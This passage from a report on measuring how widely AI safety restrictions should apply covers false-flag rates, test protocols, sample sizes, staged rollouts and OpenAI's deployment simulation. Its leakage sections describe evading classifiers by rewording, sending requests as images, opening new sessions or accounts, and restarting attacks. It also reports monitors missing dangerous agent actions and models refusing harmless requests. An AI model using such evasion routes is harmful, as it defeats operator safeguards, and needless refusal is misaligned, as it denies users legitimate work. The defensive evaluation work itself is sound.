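| The rest of the session | 2.5% | 65% |
| The account, for a week | 9% | 83% |

These figures assume a complete block. If the operator switches the rest of the session to a model whose answers are 10% less valuable, the 2.5% becomes 0.25%. The figures also assume that users stay in the restricted session. Someone who immediately opens a new one loses much less, so an operator needs to record what users do after a flag.

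An average can also hide large differences between users. A false-flag rate of 0.1% could mean that every user has that rate, or that 1% of users have a rate of 10% and everyone else has a rate of zero. In the second case, week-long account restrictions would leave users restricted for an average of 0.9% of the time, a tenth of the earlier figure, but the affected 1% would be restricted for 91% of the time.

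Vals AI found a similar pattern when it tested Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures instead of going to Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93% to about 56%. The refusals therefore caused a large loss on these questions only for developers who hadn't set up fallback.

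*Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the first such classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Because an average can hide such differences, an operator should also report the loss of legitimate use for each profession it can identify and for the worst-affected users.

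### Why rates per session and per request differ

Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues reported, because a classifier has many chances to raise a flag during a session.

If 0.1% of requests are flagged and flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in a 50-request session is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. Converting a session rate into a request rate therefore requires knowing the session length. Under the same independence assumption, if 5% of sessions contain a flag, the rate per request is about 0.5% for sessions of ten requests and 0.026% for sessions of 200.

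Repeated flags make the conversion even less reliable. If a server's name triggers the classifier on every request, as Famulare suspected in his case, a session with 50 flags still counts only once. If every request in the affected sessions raises a flag, a session rate of 5% means 5% of all requests are flagged. Operators should publish both rates, along with the share of requests that went unanswered or got a weaker answer.

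### Testing how far a restriction extends

An operator may not know the real scope of its own restrictions, particularly if several safeguards interact. It can find out by triggering a restriction and then sending harmless requests that have nothing to do with the trigger:

1. Prepare about ten harmless requests, some in the same modality as the trigger and some in another. If the trigger concerns a picture, the set could include a drawing of a bicycle and a spreadsheet formula.
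2. Open a session on a fresh test account and send an ordinary request. Then send a forbidden request that reliably triggers the restriction.
3. Send the harmless requests in random order, and repeat them in a new session and in another product on the same account.
4. Run control sessions on other fresh accounts. Replace the forbidden request with a permitted one on the same subject, with the same attachments, and keep everything else the same.
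5. Repeat the harmless requests after an hour, a day and a week to find out how long the restriction lasts.

The control sessions need an earlier turn because conversation history can change a model's behaviour even without a safety restriction. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all nine models tested complied less with a request after answering an ordinary earlier turn. Comparing the triggered sessions with empty ones could therefore make a restriction look wider than it is.

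Testers should record delays and weaker answers as well as refusals. They also need to know which model answered, because a reply from a fallback model can look normal. Vaughan notes that, for Codex, testers can find this in the API's response logs.

The pattern of affected requests then indicates the scope.

| Harmless requests affected after the trigger | Likely scope |
|---|---|
| None | The response |
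| Only those in the same modality and session | The modality, for that session |
| All those in the session, but none in a new one | The session |
| Those in new sessions, but only in one product | The account, within that product |
| Those in other products too | The whole account |
| Those from a colleague's account | The organisation |

DeVilling's results, for example, match the second row. Outside researchers can run this kind of test on sessions, but deliberately triggering an account restriction may get them banned. Operators could solve this by giving them test accounts.

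### Testing whether the same harm is still available

To measure leakage, testers try to get the forbidden result by routes the restriction might not cover. They can reword the request, put it in an image, open a new session, move to another product or use a second account. If they can get the answer in a new session a minute later, the restriction has mostly just delayed them.

Each route should be tested with both harmful and harmless requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two safety classifiers that read only text. When requests arrived as images, the classifiers blocked none of the 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, or 100 ordinary requests. They could tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the requests arrived as text. A tester who sent only harmless images would have reported that the classifiers caused no collateral loss, even though the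 classifiers never received the images.

*BioFirewall* (2026) gives a similar warning about models. It asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and counted how often each one refused.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Haiku's zero for harmless sequences isn't the best result, because Haiku didn't flag any toxins either. Opus refused far fewer harmless sequences than Sonnet, and the difference between them on toxins was small enough to be due to chance. These results come from a screening task, so they don't show how much dangerous help each model would give.

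To measure whether the scope was right for a fallback model, the operator should give that model the dangerous tasks directly and grade its answers. Anthropic reported that classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but it ran the test with fallback switched off. The result covers only what Fable 5 contributed, whereas a real user would also have received answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8.

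A leakage test should also let the attacker start again after being blocked. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and could restart or rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. This tests a session restriction better than a list of single requests does, because real attackers can also restart or rewind. A test of an account restriction should also let the attacker buy or open new accounts within a fixed budget.

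### How many trials a rare rate needs

If testers send n harmless requests and the system refuses none, the true refusal rate may still be above zero. The largest rate r that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, r is about 3 / n. To rule out a refusal rate above 0.1%, testers therefore need about 3,000 harmless requests without a refusal. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000.

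In DeVilling's control sessions, ChatGPT refused none of 40 image requests, but by his method the true refusal rate could still have been as high as 8.8%. The 40 requests came from only ten sessions. If a fault affects whole sessions, four requests in the same session are closer to one trial than to four, and with ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 31%. A test this small would probably miss a restriction that wrongly affected one session in 50, though that doesn't weaken his main finding.

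Comparing two rare rates takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false flags from 0.1% to 0.2%, an operator needs about 23,500 independent requests under each version. For account restrictions, the relevant sample size is usually the number of accounts, because 1,000 requests from one biologist mostly show how the classifier treats that biologist.

### Comparing narrow and wide rules on past traffic

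Before enforcing a wider restriction, an operator can log what it would have done, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their classifiers for a month. To evaluate scope, the operator should leave the existing narrow safeguard running and log which additional requests the wider one would have stopped. Users keep their existing protection while the operator collects the data.

Suppose an operator withholds only flagged responses and is considering restricting the rest of the session as well. In a month, it records 10,000 sessions with a flag. After the first flag in each session, users send a total of 200,000 more requests that the system answers. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 of these requests and find that ten are harmful.

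If the sample is representative, the session restriction would have stopped about 2,000 harmful answers and 198,000 harmless ones, or 99 harmless answers per harmful one. The sample contains only ten harmful cases, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 210. By the earlier break-even rule, the restriction is worthwhile only if a typical harmful answer does more harm than losing 99 useful ones. That is probably true of help with a weapon but not of help with spam.

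This estimate assumes that people would have behaved the same way under the wider rule. If half of the harmful users had opened a new session and got the same answers there, the rule would have prevented only 1,000 harmful answers, and the ratio would have doubled to 198. Harmless users would also have moved to new sessions, which would have reduced the loss.

Reviewers also need to sample traffic that no classifier flagged. Otherwise, the comparison leaves out every harmful session that the first classifier missed, and both rules look better than they are.

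Public conversations are a rough substitute for an operator's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of requests in WildChat, a public collection of chats with older models. On production traffic, one refused requests at almost twice the rate of the other. Matching overall rates could also hide differences between kinds of requests. When the researchers set a probe to the same 0.1% rate as other classifiers, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others did.

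These measurements require stored data. Anthropic retains Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. With Fable 5.1, the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it plans to introduce in phases that will keep business customers' data in cloud storage only the customer controls. This is better for privacy, but an operator that wanted to replay a customer's past traffic under a different rule might need the customer's help.

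### Staged rollout

Past traffic can't show how people will respond to a new restriction, so the next step is to apply it to a small random share of accounts and compare them with the rest. The operator should choose whole accounts instead of individual requests, because a user who meets the old rule in one session and the new one in the next will react to both. To test an organisation-level rule, it should choose whole organisations.

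A staged rollout measures collateral loss much better than leakage. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 accounts were malicious. If the operator applies the new rule to 1% of accounts, that group will contain, on average, 9,999 harmless accounts and one malicious one. The operator can learn a lot about how the rule affects harmless users but almost nothing about attackers, so it still needs people to attack the new rule.

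When the possible harm is grave, the operator shouldn't leave some accounts unprotected for comparison. It can start with the wide restriction and test narrower ones in stages, as long as each first passes the leakage tests. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop, such as one confirmed case of serious help to an attacker.

Anthropic released its narrower biology classifier for Fable 5 on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and other outside platforms to follow. It did not say it was running an experiment, but until the other platforms were updated, it could have compared the change in fallback rates on the updated platforms with the change on the rest. Comparing the two groups' rates directly would be misleading, because a drug company using Bedrock asks different questions from a student using the Claude app.

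An operator can also add a second check before it acts on an account. *SIRF* (2026) describes a system, in use for several months outside AI assistants, that re-examines users whom a simpler model has flagged. The system automatically escalates the cases it is most confident are bad, about 10% of the total, and releases those it is most confident are harmless. The rest stay under the original restriction. The releases corrected about a fifth of the simpler model's false positives. The researchers published only relative figures, without exact thresholds or margins of error, so readers can't tell how many harmless users the system wrongly escalated.

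### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the most detailed published account of testing a model on past conversations. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has a new model write the next response. Automated graders count how often the new model misbehaves, and OpenAI uses that count to forecast its behavior after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

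OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models. It reports that forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger. GPT-5.4 was predicted to misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real systems, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

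The simulation's forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed a lot between models. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, they were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts were closer than that assumption for eight.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the method to forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 responses would break its harassment policy, and that sexual content violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. These figures describe what the model writes before the outer safeguards act, so they help an operator estimate how much a response-level block will have to catch, but not how much it will miss.

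The published forecasts also leave out collateral loss, because they cover harmful content and misaligned actions but not needless refusals. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model's behaviour, so it could presumably measure needless refusals too. That would be a good way to estimate the loss from withholding individual responses.

It would be much less informative about wider restrictions, because the simulation replaces one response and then stops. If the new model refuses, nobody knows whether the user would have rephrased the request, opened a new session or given up. The method also can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which could include the most dangerous misuse. And the main study excluded Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, as well as conversations with attached files, so it probably missed many of the programmers and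 scientists who are most affected by false flags.

Another part of the study is more promising for tool restrictions. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, with another model imitating the tools' replies. When that model had enough information about the original task, the imitation was so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real run was right only about half the time. An operator could use a similar set-up to take one tool away from an agent and count how many tasks it still finishes.

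### Signs of the wrong scope

A disproportionate share of complaints from one profession often means that a restriction is too wide. If biologists make up 0.2% of users but send 30% of the complaints, they are overrepresented 150-fold, and the classifier is probably reacting to their subject. The complaints about Fable 5's hidden limits came mainly from AI researchers, and Vaughan found dozens of reports of false cybersecurity flags from developers using Codex.

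Complaints can have causes other than a safety restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had faced a wave of complaints earlier in the year from developers who said changes to Claude Code had made it worse. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a member suspected the company of secretly testing different models on users. An operator should check complaints against its own record of flags before changing a safeguard. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the scope is right, because users may not know about a restriction or may leave without complaining.

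If refusals stop when a user starts a new session, the restriction may have been too broad, too narrow, or both. It covered too much of the original session if the refused requests were harmless, and it was too narrow to stop a determined user if a harmful request also succeeds in the new session. Repeated successful appeals by the same person suggest that legitimate work is triggering an account restriction.

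Harmful projects that investigators find only in retrospect are the clearest sign that the scope was too narrow. The operator should go back to the first flag and work out which restriction would have stopped the project, and when. It must also count how many harmless accounts the same rule would have flagged. If there are 2,000, one missed attacker may not justify suspending them all, though it might justify reviewing them.

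### Published measurements at each level

Public evidence is strongest for restrictions on single responses and individual agent actions. For wider restrictions, companies mostly publish how often they impose them. It is hard to tell from those counts how much legitimate work the restrictions prevent or how much harm continues elsewhere.

| Level | Collateral loss | Leakage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
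| Response | Cunningham and colleagues: 0.05% of production queries refused | OpenAI: monitors missed 5.2% of biology and 19.4% of cybersecurity test cases | Both errors on the same traffic, and the loss by profession |
| Tool | Anthropic: auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions | Anthropic: auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions; an outside test found 81% of dangerous actions missed | What users lose when an operator removes a whole tool |
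| Modality | DeVilling: 116 of 120 harmless image requests refused after a trigger | *0%, 45%, or 99%*: two text classifiers blocked no harmful requests sent as images | Repeated tests on current products |
| Session | Anthropic: safeguards triggered in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions | OpenAI: latest models over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations | The loss after the first flag, and how often harm resumes in a new session |
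| Account | Anthropic: 42,000 reversals, against 11.4 million bans, in half a year | Anthropic: about 24,000 fraudulent accounts found in three distillation campaigns | Mistakes among bans nobody appealed, and how many banned users return |
| Organisation | OpenAI: rules for revoking access, but no figures | No known figures | How many innocent users lose access, and how often |
| All users | Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, with no estimate of the work lost | Anthropic: all eight models tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration | An independent estimate of the harm prevented |
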